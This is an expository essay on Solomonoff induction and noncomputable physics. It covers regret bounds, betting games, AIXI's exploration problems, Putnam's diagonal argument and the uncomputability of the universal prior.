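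Whether it would be more than that depends on where the new ideas come from. For every level of accuracy, some program prints a good enough approximation. If physicists always found one and always knew that it was right, their combined work would compute the number. So if their reasoning is computable and the number is not, they must make a mistake or get stuck at some level of accuracy.

The regret bound implies that such a theory also gives them no lasting advantage over M, as long as their reasoning is computable. If M's data include their derivations, M can also learn that measurements agree with the derivations, just as it learned to rely on the sheet.

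Geroch and Hartle also explain why a theory is needed. They call a number measurable if a technician with unprepared raw materials could follow a finite set of instructions and obtain the number to any requested accuracy. Every computable number is measurable, because the technician can follow instructions for building a computer. But experiments alone can never show that a number is measurable, because the readings might stop converging at the next level of accuracy, and only a theory can rule that out.

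Geroch and Hartle suggest that when a familiar theory of physics specifies a value for a measurable number, that number is computable. Quantum gravity might be an exception. One version of it calculates averages by summing over all possible four-dimensional geometries, counting each underlying shape once. The obvious way of calculating these averages fails because no algorithm can decide in general whether two descriptions give the same four-dimensional shape. Geroch and Hartle add that another method might succeed, and that the final theory might look quite different.

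Someone might still reject a theory because people can't check all of its predictions. In *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Koskensilta (2004) quotes Piyush Kurur, who asked how anybody could check a theory in which some fundamental constant equals omega. Kurur thought every prediction of a theory should be verifiable in principle, but Koskensilta did not see why.

Physicists trust theories far beyond the cases they have tested. If a theory had passed every test people could carry out and implied that a certain device solves the halting problem, physicists would have a reason to believe the device solves it, which a lookup table could not provide. But the reason would be the theory's simplicity and its success elsewhere. A rival theory that agreed with it on every observation people will ever make would have passed the same tests.

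### Answers that nobody will check

Suppose people check 30 digits on the sheet and nobody will ever check the other 970. They may be nearly certain that the rest are right too. But M assigns probabilities only to data, and the data will never show whether those digits are right.

Defenders of M can say that it assigns probabilities only to observations and loses nothing by this. They can also point out that M has an equivalent of the belief about the sheet, which is the probability that 970 further checks would all agree if they came next in the data. Once M's predictions rely on the sheet, this probability may well be high, reduced only by the weight of hypotheses on which the agreement ends somewhere. M has no such equivalent for the claim that a halting box is right about every program, because it gives probability zero to an endless correct record.

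M's hypotheses don't supply the missing belief. Some of the programs in the mixture may use a theory in which the box is a true oracle, and others may use one in which it is a device that happens to be right whenever people check. M weighs programs only by their forecasts, so if their forecasts are the same, it can't favour the one with the better picture of the world.

Critics answer that there is a fact about the 970 digits whether or not anybody checks them. If the digits are right, someone who believes the whole sheet is correct has a truer picture of the world than someone with no opinion, even though no bet on them will ever pay out. The same goes for someone who believes that a genuine halting box is one. Kelly and Schulte's theorem implies that no computable method reaches that belief in exactly the right cases, but a belief can be true without coming from a method that would have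 worked everywhere.

No evidence could distinguish "the box is right about every program" from "the box is right about every program that people will check", so the person needs another reason to prefer the first claim. The natural reason is simplicity, since the first claim doesn't have to explain why the box would fail on programs that nobody checks. M also gives simpler hypotheses more weight, but all of its hypotheses are programs, and no program can make all the forecasts that follow from the first claim. Whether M is missing something depends on whether simplicity should count in favour of a description of the world that nobody can compute, which the bound on regret doesn't address.

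A person may also care about things they will never observe. Suppose someone wants to preserve an archive forever and has to send it beyond the reach of any signal, under the control of one of two programs. Each program destroys the archive if it ever halts. According to the box, the first program will halt and the second will not. M can forecast what people would see if they watched either program for a million years, but both might well run that long without halting. The sender wants to know whether either program will halt after that, which they will never be able to observe.

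## Whether good predictions give good decisions

People usually want forecasts to help them choose, as the sender of the archive does. M's guarantee is about log loss, which may have little to do with what a person gains or loses from a choice. Someone who uses M to place bets or pick a door therefore needs a separate argument that they will do well.

### Three games

Whether good predictions give good decisions depends on the payoffs, as three simple games show. In each game, a player responds to an unknown sequence of bits, one bit at a time.

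In the log-score game, the player states a probability for the next bit and incurs the log loss. In the bankroll game, the player starts with a sum of money and may bet any part of it on the next bit at even odds, but can't go into debt. In the dollar game, the player calls 0 or 1, wins a dollar if right and loses a dollar if wrong, and may go into debt.

The regret bound ensures that no computable player ever leads M by more than a constant in the log-score game. It also limits how far M can fall behind in the bankroll game. Suppose a player with $100 puts $70 on 1 and $30 on 0, which amounts to betting $40 on 1. If the bit is 1, the player has $140, or 2 × 0.7 times as much as before. After n rounds, a player who divides the money according to a forecast has the starting amount multiplied by 2^n times the probability that the forecasts gave to the whole sequence. M gives every string at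 least w times the probability that a forecaster with weight w gives it. A player who follows M therefore has at least w times as much money as one who starts with the same amount and follows that forecaster.

A constant difference in log score becomes a constant factor in wealth. If w is 2^−100, a rival with a 100-bit lead in the log-score game is 2^100 times richer. Over a long enough run both fortunes grow at the same average rate, which may satisfy an investor who cares only about growth but would not satisfy one who cares how much money they have.

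In the dollar game, a player who relies on M can lose without limit. The player calls whichever bit M gives the higher probability, and if every bit turns out to be the opposite, the player loses a dollar every round. Someone who always calls 0 and someone who always calls 1 have exactly opposite results, so at any point at least one of them is not in debt. Dai used a sequence like this in the 2009 thread to argue that a computable algorithm can beat M by an infinite margin.

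Both constant callers come close to breaking even. M's log loss on this sequence is at least one bit per round, so by the regret bound the log loss of Laplace's rule must be almost as high. It would be lower if either 0 or 1 were clearly more common. If the shortest program for Laplace's rule is 100 bits long, neither constant caller can be more than about $13,000 ahead or behind after a million rounds.

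### Is the dollar game fair?

On this sequence M's forecasts approach one half, so one reply is that the dollar game turns negligible differences in probability into whole dollars. A player who could sit out, or bet less when less confident, would lose very little. Yudkowsky suggested in Dai's thread that outside "devilish" environments, a limit on forecasting errors should generally limit decision errors too. Producing the sequence that defeats M requires an opponent who can work out M's forecasts, and no computer can do that.

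For computable sources Yudkowsky is right. Suppose two people guess each bit, one choosing the bit that is more probable under M and the other the bit that is more probable under the true source μ. In any round, the first person's chance of a mistake exceeds the second's by at most twice the gap between M's probability and the true one. If μ has a 100-bit program, Solomonoff's theorem limits the expected sum of the squared gaps to about 35. The expected number of extra mistakes in n rounds is therefore at most 2√(35n), or about 11,800 in a million rounds. Hutter describes tight bounds of this kind for every loss function that has a maximum.

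For a coin with a noncomputable bias, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 12,300 extra mistakes in a million tosses if Laplace's rule has a 100-bit program. So a noncomputable source does not by itself make a player who relies on M do badly.

The reply is that people often can't abstain. A doctor who is evenly divided between two treatments still has to give one of them. A defender who claims that devilish sequences are rare also needs a measure of how likely various noncomputable sequences are. Dai's argument from Berry's paradox suggests that any such measure will leave something out.

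Other methods of predicting bits can also do badly in the dollar game. For any deterministic method, there is a sequence that contradicts every prediction. If the method is an ordinary algorithm, that sequence is computable, because a machine can run the algorithm and print the opposite of each predicted bit. M at least has the advantage that only a noncomputable sequence can contradict all its predictions.

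### Calling at random

A player can avoid being contradicted every time by calling at random. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a method called multiplicative weights.

1. Give every computable strategy for calling bits a starting weight, with the weights adding up to at most one.
2. In each round, pick a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and make its call.
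3. After the bit appears, multiply the weight of every strategy that called it wrongly by e^−η, where η (eta) is a small positive number.

The opponent may know all the weights but must fix the bit before the random draw. Suppose the player's chance of a mistake in some round is p. The strategies that call wrongly then hold a share p of the total weight, so the total shrinks by a factor of 1 − p(1 − e^−η). The natural logarithm of this factor is at most −ηp + η²/8. A strategy that starts with weight w and makes L mistakes still has a weight of w · e^−ηL at the end, and the total can't be smaller than that. Combining the two facts, the player's expected number of mistakes in n rounds is at most

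L + ln(1/w)/η + ηn/8.

The best choice of η for a given n and w makes the excess over L equal to √(n ln(1/w)/2).

The player therefore expects to make at most 589 more mistakes than a strategy with weight 2^−100 in 10,000 rounds, and at most 5,887 more in a million. As a share of rounds, this bound falls from about 5.9% to 0.59%, but the total keeps growing. In the million-round game, η is about 0.024, so each mistake reduces a strategy's weight by only about 2%. M's own weights can change much more abruptly, since a hypothesis that gave the actual bit no probability immediately drops to zero weight.

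One alternative, which may seem simpler, is to keep M and call 1 with whatever probability M gives it. This would get about half the calls right on the sequence that contradicts M. But on a coin that lands on 1 in 70% of tosses, it would be wrong 42% of the time, while always calling 1 is wrong only 30% of the time. Multiplicative weights avoid these extra mistakes because the pool includes strategies such as "always call 1".

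### Which games have a best player

M is lower semicomputable and does at least roughly as well as every other lower semicomputable hypothesis, so it is the best in its own class. The randomised player seems to lack this property. In *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now*, a forum user called cousin_it asked whether anything similar exists for games other than log score. cousin_it applied multiplicative weights to all lower semicomputable randomised strategies. A machine could approximate the result, but apparently not from below, so it seemed to fall outside the class it was competing with.

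For the dollar game, cousin_it asked for a player whose winnings stay within a constant of every rival's. Someone replied by proposing to test any candidate against the two constant callers on random data, but later became suspicious of the reasoning. A simpler version of the test gives a definite answer. After n fair coin flips, the better constant caller has net winnings of about 0.8√n dollars on average, which is roughly $800 after a million flips. No player can expect to win anything by calling fair coin flips, so the average gap between any player and the better constant caller grows without limit. Therefore no player stays within a constant of both, whether or not a computer could carry out the player's method, and the growing total in the bound for multiplicative weights is unavoidable.

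Other games do have a best strategy. *Predictive Complexity and Generalized Entropy Rate of Stationary Ergodic Processes* (Ghosh and Nandakumar, 2012) describes work associated with Vladimir Vovk on "mixable" games, in which some strategy loses at most a constant more than any other lower semicomputable strategy, on every sequence. That strategy's total loss on a sequence is called the sequence's predictive complexity. For log loss, this is essentially M's total loss.

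A game is mixable if a player can always merge a pool of forecasts into one forecast that is good enough whichever bit comes. The merged forecast's loss must not exceed

−(1/η) · ln(the weighted average of e^(−η · loss) over the pool)

for some fixed positive η. With log loss in natural units and η = 1, averaging the probabilities achieves exactly this, which is how M works. Squared error also passes the test. With a penalty of (p − b)² for giving probability p to a 1 when the bit is b, a mixture never falls more than ½ ln(1/w) behind a strategy with weight w, or about 35 for a weight of 2^−100.

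The dollar game fails the test. If "always call 0" and "always call 1" have equal weight and each mistake counts as one unit of loss, the formula with η = 1 requires a loss of at most 0.38 whichever bit comes. But calling at random gives an expected loss of 0.5, and favouring either bit raises the expected loss if the other one comes. Smaller values of η raise the limit towards 0.5, but it always stays below 0.5. Yuri Kalnishkan and Michael Vyugin treat the general problem in *On the Absence of Predictive Complexity for Some Games*.

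So the regret bound carries over from log loss to any decision whose losses have this shape. Ghosh and Nandakumar also prove, for a restricted class of these games, that the best strategy's average loss approaches the lowest expected average loss of any strategy, including strategies that no computer could carry out. This holds on almost every sequence from a stationary ergodic source, which is roughly one whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any single long record.

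### A bet on Busy Beaver numbers

Yudkowsky asked for a natural case in which M makes bad decisions, without an opponent designed to defeat it. Dai replied with a bet on the sequence with Busy Beaver blocks, whose lengths are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on. In each round the player bets either on 0, which pays 1 unit if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise, or on 1, which pays 2^−100 units whatever the next bit is.

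After the first few blocks, a person who knows what the sequence is should always bet on 1, because the small payments will add up to far more than the single unit a bet on 0 would win when the next zero arrives. A player who relies on M bets on 0 whenever M gives a zero a probability above 2^−100. Dai argued that this will happen in rounds with short descriptions, such as when the current block reaches 2b or 3b² + 4 ones, where b is the number of ones in the last block. But no short calculation leads from one of these Busy Beaver numbers to the next, so the player keeps giving up the small payment without winning the unit.

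The total amount the player gives up this way is at most M's total log loss, in natural units, on the rounds where a one comes. When M gives zero a probability above 2^−100 and a one comes, the player gives up 2^−100 units, and M's log loss in that round is at least as large.

That loss is small because, for each program in M's mixture, the mixture also contains one that imitates it up to its k-th zero and then prints ones forever. At the start of the block after the k-th zero, these imitating programs together hold at least 2^−(K(k) + c) of the weight, where c is a constant. M's loss on the ones in that block is therefore at most K(k) + c bits, however long the block is. If this bound is 40 bits, the player gives up at most about 28 units per block, and at most about 280 units over the first ten blocks. The tenth block alone has BB(512) ones, so the loss per round is too small to express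 in ordinary notation.

Dai described M as doing infinitely worse than a person in this game. The argument makes it plausible that M's player wastes some bets in the early blocks. It doesn't prove that the total loss grows without limit, because after many blocks M might learn that the zeros never come in rounds with short descriptions.

### What the stakes conceal

The loss in Dai's game looks small partly because it is measured in units of the prize. If every payoff were 2^100 times larger, the player would choose between a guaranteed dollar and a chance of winning 2^100 dollars, and would make the same decisions as before. During the first billion rounds of a long block, M assigns a zero a probability of at least about 2^−50 in every round, ignoring a constant factor. So the player turns down the dollar every time and wins nothing, while someone who always bets on 1 collects a billion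 dollars. The bound on the total loss is still correct, but it allows about 28 × 2^100 wasted bets in a single block, and the average loss per round will not become small within anyone's lifetime.

This is a stronger form of Dai's objection, but to prefer the certain dollar, the person must be sure to within about one part in 10^30 that the next bit is not a zero. That includes being sure that they have identified the sequence correctly. Someone who had guessed the rule from only a few blocks would have more doubt than that, and to maximize expected value they should take the same gamble as M's player.

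Dai also offered a version in which the blocks grow more slowly, in case the Busy Beaver blocks made mistakes too rare to matter. Each block's length is the smallest number greater than the previous length that no program of 100 bits or fewer can compute from the earlier lengths. Dai calculated that the length increases by at most 2^101 from one block to the next. The increase must also be at least about 2^87, ignoring a constant factor, because a program of 100 bits or fewer could compute the next length if the increase were smaller.

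The limit on the loss per block is the same as before, because the argument works for any sequence of blocks. In the n-th block, always betting on 1 earns at least about n/8,000 units. In the ten-millionth block, that is at least 1,200 units. If M's loss on the ones is at most 40 bits in that block, M's player earns at most about 28 units less, a shortfall of roughly 2%. The number of rounds grows as the square of the number of blocks, so the total loss can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. This is close to the rate for multiplicative weights in the dollar game, but M's player doesn't need to bet at random.

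These limits would matter little if the prizes could keep growing. Dai imagined offering the person who gives a zero the probability 1/BB(100) a prize of BB(101) for correctly betting on it. The person can prove that the bet is worth taking without being able to calculate either number. M's player would take the bet too, since M gives a zero a far higher probability than 1/BB(100) in any round that people will reach. So comparing two options can be easier than computing the value of either. Demski found it hard to see how such beliefs would lead to action in general. Dai agreed that for some pairs of options nobody could prove which was better, and that deciding between them would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics.

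### An agent that finds an oracle

In all these games the player's choices have no effect on the data. Dai considered a different situation, in which the world contains a halting oracle that an agent has to discover and use, and asked whether an agent with the universal prior would do at least as well as a person.

The usual model of such an agent is AIXI, which Hutter designed by combining the universal prior with a theory of rational choice. In every cycle, AIXI outputs an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions so far and output percepts. AIXI keeps the programs that fit its history and gives the shorter ones more weight. It then finds the plan for its remaining actions with the highest total reward, averaged over those programs, and takes the plan's first action. Like M, AIXI is not computable.

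Hutter's description assumes that the environment comes from a computable distribution. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also defines the guarantee as the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments. If the world contains an oracle, that average leaves out the agent's own environment.

AIXI could still learn to use an oracle. Suppose it can pay one cent to ask the box about a program and then bet a dollar on what mathematicians will later announce about that program. As with the sheet of omega's digits, a short program can model the box's answers as coin flips and predict that every announcement will agree with them. AIXI will come to rely on this short program once it has seen enough agreement. It will then pay the cent and bet on the box's answer, as a person would.

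But AIXI first has to ask the box. Suppose the program that connects the box with the announcements is 20 bits longer than one in which the box is useless. AIXI then gives the connection a probability of about one in a million. If the box would be worth 50 cents a round for a million rounds, the expected gain from trying it is about 48 cents, so AIXI will pay a few cents to ask. If the program is 40 bits longer, the expected gain is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, so AIXI never asks and never gets the evidence that would raise the probability.

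A person with the same opinions and the same goal would not ask, either. People might begin with better opinions because they have heard what the aliens said or watched somebody else use the box, but AIXI could also raise the probability if its history contained the same information. So nobody has shown that AIXI must use an oracle worse than a person would, and no theorem guarantees that it will use one equally well. The regret bound compares two forecasters on the same data, but two agents who ask different questions get different data.

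### Choices that nobody can undo

Even in a computable world, no agent can have a guarantee as general as M's regret bound. A game with only one decision shows why. In the first round the player chooses left or right. In one possible world, left pays a dollar in every later round and right costs a dollar, and in another world the payments are reversed. Even if the player chooses at random, the expected winnings are zero or less in at least one of these worlds, because left and right can't both have a probability above one half. In that world, the trivial strategy of choosing the winning direction gains a dollar per round forever.

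Both worlds have very short programs, so noncomputable physics is not the cause of the problem. M can recover from a bad forecast because the next bit arrives whatever M predicted, but an agent that has gone through the wrong door may never get to choose again.

The same difficulty undermines claims that AIXI is optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some choices of universal Turing machine make AIXI misbehave drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how the prior can favour one policy so strongly that AIXI follows it forever, even though another would earn more, as long as the favoured policy does not do too badly. For example, a prior might assign high probability to disaster after any departure from the policy. AIXI would then never depart from it, and so never learn that the disaster would not happen.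 With such a prior, AIXI would not consult the halting box even if doing so carried no penalty.

Changing the universal machine changes M's total log loss by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter point out that nobody knows a comparable result for AIXI. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This is because for every policy, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly that policy's behaviour, so Pareto optimality doesn't separate good policies from bad ones.

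Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, defends it in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a post Wyeth retitled after deciding that "rebuttals" was a drastic overstatement. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable for an agent not to explore if it expects exploring to be too dangerous. The choice of universal machine encodes some knowledge or prejudice, which no agent can avoid. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. If its predictions about other actions are wrong, people can correct them by giving it a suitable record of someone taking those actions.

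For the halting box, such a record might show people asking questions, betting on the answers and winning. This is a fair defence of AIXI as a learner, but AIXI's success then depends on someone else having already found the oracle, and Dai's question was about finding it.

Adding exploration helps in many environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports an earlier theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, AIXI included, always ends up within a given margin of the best possible value in every environment of a class if that margin is below a quarter. The paper proposes an agent that acts at random with a small probability and predicts its future rewards directly, without simulating the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current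 beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

### Keeping up with every computable strategy

A defender of M might ask for less than the best possible reward. Perhaps an agent can do about as well as any computable strategy in any world, as M does in forecasting. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, prove a result of this kind whose only assumption about how the environment produces its losses is that the loss in any round has a limit.

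The algorithm "Follow or Explore" treats every program as an adviser. Most of the time it randomly adjusts the scores for the advisers' past performance and follows one that scores well. Occasionally it follows one chosen at random, but less and less often. It gets results only for the adviser it followed, so it has to estimate how the others would have done.

The benefit of following an adviser may appear only after several rounds. Poland and Hutter illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent copies the player's previous move. An algorithm that compares single rounds will rate defecting as best, and its defections will lead the opponent to keep defecting. Follow or Explore gives each adviser control for longer and longer periods,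 so it can detect that steady cooperation does better.

After T rounds, the average loss exceeds that of any given computable adviser by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/10), up to constants. At that rate, cutting the excess to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. Poland and Hutter can improve the exponent to nearly −1/3 by accepting a larger constant, but the constants are already enormous. In the T^(−1/10) version, an adviser with weight w may not join the pool until decision number (1/w)^16, which is 2^1600 for a weight of 2^−100. Poland and Hutter remark that a good strategy for a moderately complex task might take only 500 bits to write down, yet its weight of 2^−500 is practically indistinguishable from zero.

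Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the theorem compares the algorithm with what each adviser's advice achieves in the situation the algorithm has already created. Poland and Hutter give the example of a player who stays in heaven as long as they pray, and goes to hell forever if they curse once. An algorithm that tries everything will curse sooner or later. After that, the adviser who recommends praying does just as badly as the other advisers, so the algorithm has low regret even though it is in hell.

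The guarantee is more useful when the player can recover from mistakes. Poland and Hutter prove that their algorithm's long-run performance is optimal in a broad class of environments if some computable strategy can always return to an ideal course of events within a fixed number of steps. Recovery without a fixed time limit is not enough. For example, if escaping a bad state at time t requires taking the same action t times in a row, the algorithm's own exploration will almost surely leave it trapped there eventually.

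Exploring more is not always better. In simulations of the game of chicken, where each player hopes the other will give way, Follow or Explore learned to outlast any simple opponent that gives in after a fixed number of rounds, no matter how many. AIXI did not learn to outlast the stubborn ones. But when the two algorithms played each other, AIXI learned faster and Follow or Explore gave way. Poland and Hutter doubted that any one balance between exploring and using what one knows is best in every case.

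### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

AIXI's own behaviour raises the same problem as a noncomputable world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that uses M to predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. Its actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the process that generates its history is outside the mixture even if the rest of the world is computable.

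Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each percept copies the last action. Using the result of Lattimore and colleagues on copied bits, they show that for some sequences of actions the agent fails to learn this rule, and that normalising M fixes this. The normalised version learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are, but the theorem doesn't cover environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter chose the harmful actions as an adversary would, and they point out that the agent might never take such actions itself. They don't know whether the agent behaves well in reasonable environments.

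With a halting box, the normalised version will learn to predict that later announcements will agree with the box's answers, if it sees enough of them. But its predictions about what would have happened if it had acted differently are not guaranteed to be accurate.

In *robust* learning, each hypothesis states some facts about the environment, and an adversary may decide everything else. The learner tries to do as well as someone who knows which hypothesis is true but not what the adversary will do. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) contrasts this with competing against a fixed class of strategies, as Follow or Explore does. When the learner sees only the results of its own choices, the regret in the fixed-class approach can grow with the square root of the number of strategies, which is far too fast for a large class.

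A hypothesis of this kind could specify that the announcements will agree with the box without specifying what the box will answer. It would be true in the world of Dai's story, although every complete computable description of that world is false. An agent that believed it would have a reason to consult the box before betting, without assuming that the answers are coin flips. But the agent would still have to learn that the hypothesis is true, and if its first choice is between two doors that lock behind it, it has to choose before it can learn anything.

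## Whether the agent itself is computable

The argument that a noncomputable world does not harm universal induction relies on comparing M only with forecasters that follow an algorithm. If people are such forecasters, they cannot outpredict M by more than a constant, but they cannot use M either. If people can draw on noncomputable physics in their thinking, the comparison does not cover them.

### A sequence that defeats any algorithm

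Putnam published his diagonal argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg presents it as a conflict between two demands on a universal predictor. The predictor should eventually detect every computable pattern and be computable itself, but no predictor meets both demands.

You can defeat a given forecaster by running it on the bits so far and choosing as the next bit whichever one it assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. One such forecaster is Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n bits.

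| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The sequence alternates, but Laplace's rule never gives the next bit a probability above one half. After a million bits its total loss is about 1,000,010 bits, slightly worse than guessing.

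If we repair the rule by mixing it with a forecaster that expects alternation, the same procedure produces a new sequence that defeats the mixture, because the mixture is also an algorithm. A machine that can run the forecaster can also run the procedure, so the sequence is always computable. If a forecast is so close to one half that the machine can't determine which bit is less likely, it can choose either one, and the forecaster gains a negligible amount.

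A computable agent therefore fails in some computable worlds, although M learns all the sequences these worlds produce. If a forecaster's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the sequence that defeats it has a program of about 1,000 bits plus a constant, and M's total loss on the sequence is no higher than that. The forecaster loses about a million bits in a million rounds. So the regret bound applies to M, but not to the algorithm that someone would have to use in its place.

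### How complex a powerful predictor must be

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg 2018, first appeared in 2006) uses the diagonal sequence, which may seem contrived, to derive a general limit on computable predictors. Legg's predictors guess each bit outright, and they learn a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes on it.

Some simple predictors learn very complex sequences. "Always guess 0" learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it begins with a million random bits. But a predictor that learns every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate must be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, a program of fewer than n bits could generate the sequence made by reversing each of its predictions, so the predictor would have to learn a sequence it always gets wrong.

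Legg's construction shows that a predictor of slightly more than n bits is enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. At each step it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed one bit more than the data contain. It then picks one of these that agrees with the data and uses its next bit as the prediction. Writing down h takes about n bits, and no algorithm can calculate h for every n.

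Legg also proves that for every n there is a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. Such sequences take extremely long to compute, because one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program outputs the n-th bit in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits so far. After 20 bits, it has to run about two million programs for about two million steps each. The result still holds if a faster-growing computable function replaces 2^n.

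For a computable agent, the boundary between computable and noncomputable worlds matters less than it first appears. Given enough time, the agent can learn every pattern that a program can produce within some fixed computable time limit. A pattern that takes longer to produce may be just as unpredictable to the agent as one that no program can produce.

People might not even be able to recognise a powerful predictor. Legg shows that in any given formal system there is a complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. If there were such a proof for a complexity of a million bits, a short program could search through all proofs, find it and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is a contradiction, because any predictor that powerful needs a description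 of about a million bits.

### Why nobody can run M

Putnam's argument, applied to M, shows that M is not computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers the sequence that always takes the bit M thinks less likely. If M were computable, this sequence would be too, so it would have a positive weight in the mixture. If that weight were 2^−100, for example, M would give every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−100. But M gives each successive bit a probability of at most one half, so the first 101 bits have a probability of at most 2^−101, which is a contradiction.

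M is lower semicomputable, so a machine can approach its values from below. But a forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), which may move in either direction as the estimates of both numbers rise, so further computation doesn't necessarily improve a rough forecast.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no machine can approach M's forecasts from below. If a machine could, it could search for a run of ones after which M gives another 1 a probability above one half, print that run followed by a 0, and start again. Each search would succeed, because M learns any sequence that is all ones from some point on. The machine would therefore print a computable sequence on which M makes infinitely many large errors, which Solomonoff's theorem rules out.

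M's forecasts are only limit computable. An algorithm can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and there is no general way to tell when the estimates are close. To make a forecast, the user has to stop at one of them. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the user is running a computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the user is doing something that no algorithm can do.

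### Approximations that never agree

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two common defences of the theory conflict. Defenders answer the objection that M depends on the choice of programming language by saying that different versions of M almost surely converge as the data grow. They answer the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations, but these approximations are not guaranteed to converge with each other.

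By Putnam's argument, every computable distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. Neth's example is the fair coin, which rules out the sequence of all zeros. After 20 zeros in a row, a forecaster that starts with half its weight on the fair coin and half on "always 0" gives another 0 a probability above 0.999999. A forecaster that uses only the fair coin gives it a probability of one half, however many zeros have come before.

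These two are far cruder than any serious approximation to M, but Neth's point applies to any pair of computable distributions that rule out different things. Neth cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's theorem that if one distribution gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it also gives positive probability to a future in which the same evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

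If all approximations had to rule out the same sequences, they would converge, but only because they all excluded certain computable patterns from the start, and M was appealing because it excluded none. Neth concludes that defenders must give up either guaranteed convergence or the claim that anyone can use the theory.

Someone might answer that M is their real prior and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it, much as a person can write 3.14 and mean π. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that any physical agent could have a noncomputable prior. That doubt is reasonable only if agents can't use noncomputable physics, so the dilemma depends partly on physics.

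A more modest defence remains, because the proof of the regret bound works for any mixture, including one that covers only a list of forecasters that a machine can produce. A machine can run such a mixture, and on any data, computable or not, the mixture's total loss is never much greater than that of any forecaster on the list. This is the same kind of guarantee that M would provide, but it covers fewer forecasters.

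### M as an ideal

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that M could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" even though nobody can calculate it. Philosophers similarly study ideals of rationality that no person attains. People could get closer to M by considering more programs and running each for longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proposes that any ideal for a perfect agent must at least be limit computable, so that an ordinary machine can approximate it. M's forecasts meet that requirement.

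Sterkenburg finds little substance in this defence. One version describes machine learning as gradually approaching M, but that description would fit whatever methods the field used. Any computable method counts as an approximation to M for some universal machine and some limit on running time, because one can design the machine so that this method is the only program it runs within the limit.

Another version treats M as an ideal that researchers should try to approach. Sterkenburg objects that this doesn't settle which version of M they should aim for, or which approximations are better in the short term. Every approximation also lacks the universal reliability that made M attractive. This leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to examine the assumptions their own methods inevitably rely on.

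Sterkenburg argues that one could as easily call M unsatisfactory on both of Putnam's demands as call it the best compromise between them. If a predictor need not be computable, a mixture of only the computable distributions would also converge on every computable source, and it would never predict that the data will end.

These objections count against M as something to imitate. M can also serve as a limit on what algorithms can achieve, which doesn't require anyone to approximate it. No algorithm beats M by more than a constant, so a proof that M can't predict omega also proves that no computable agent can. Yudkowsky's argument uses M in this way, so the objections don't affect it. But the argument shows only what a computable agent can't achieve, and provides no method for achieving the rest.

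### Adding a hypercomputer to a mind

In the 2009 thread, Dai asked what would happen if people could add noncomputable physics to their own minds and "start thinking uncomputable thoughts". They might then have a noncomputable prior that beats M. Dai first thought that a Bayesian agent could not do this, because it isn't supposed to change its prior. But it could build and consult a hypercomputer, and perhaps the two together would amount to an extended agent with a noncomputable prior.

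A defender of M can instead count the device as part of the environment, which makes its answers data. The person who reads them may still be computable, and if so, M includes that person's way of using them. Defenders can treat noncomputable intuitions the same way, as signals that reach the person from outside.

A reply of this kind to Yudkowsky's argument is necessary because nothing guarantees that minds are computable in a noncomputable world. The original Church-Turing thesis covers only fixed procedures, and people might also think in other ways. Much of the reason to believe that brains are computable is that physics seems to be, so someone who stops believing that physics is computable has less reason to believe that brains are. But even if some physical process is noncomputable, brains may not depend on it.

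Some program lists all the forecasts a person makes in a lifetime, but it may have to be about as long as the list. The bound on how much better than M the person can predict grows with the program's length, so in that case it would be too loose to be useful.

### What M needs to see

A person with a halting oracle can predict a million digits of omega perfectly. If the person keeps the oracle's answers private, M receives only the digits, and its total log loss is about a million bits.

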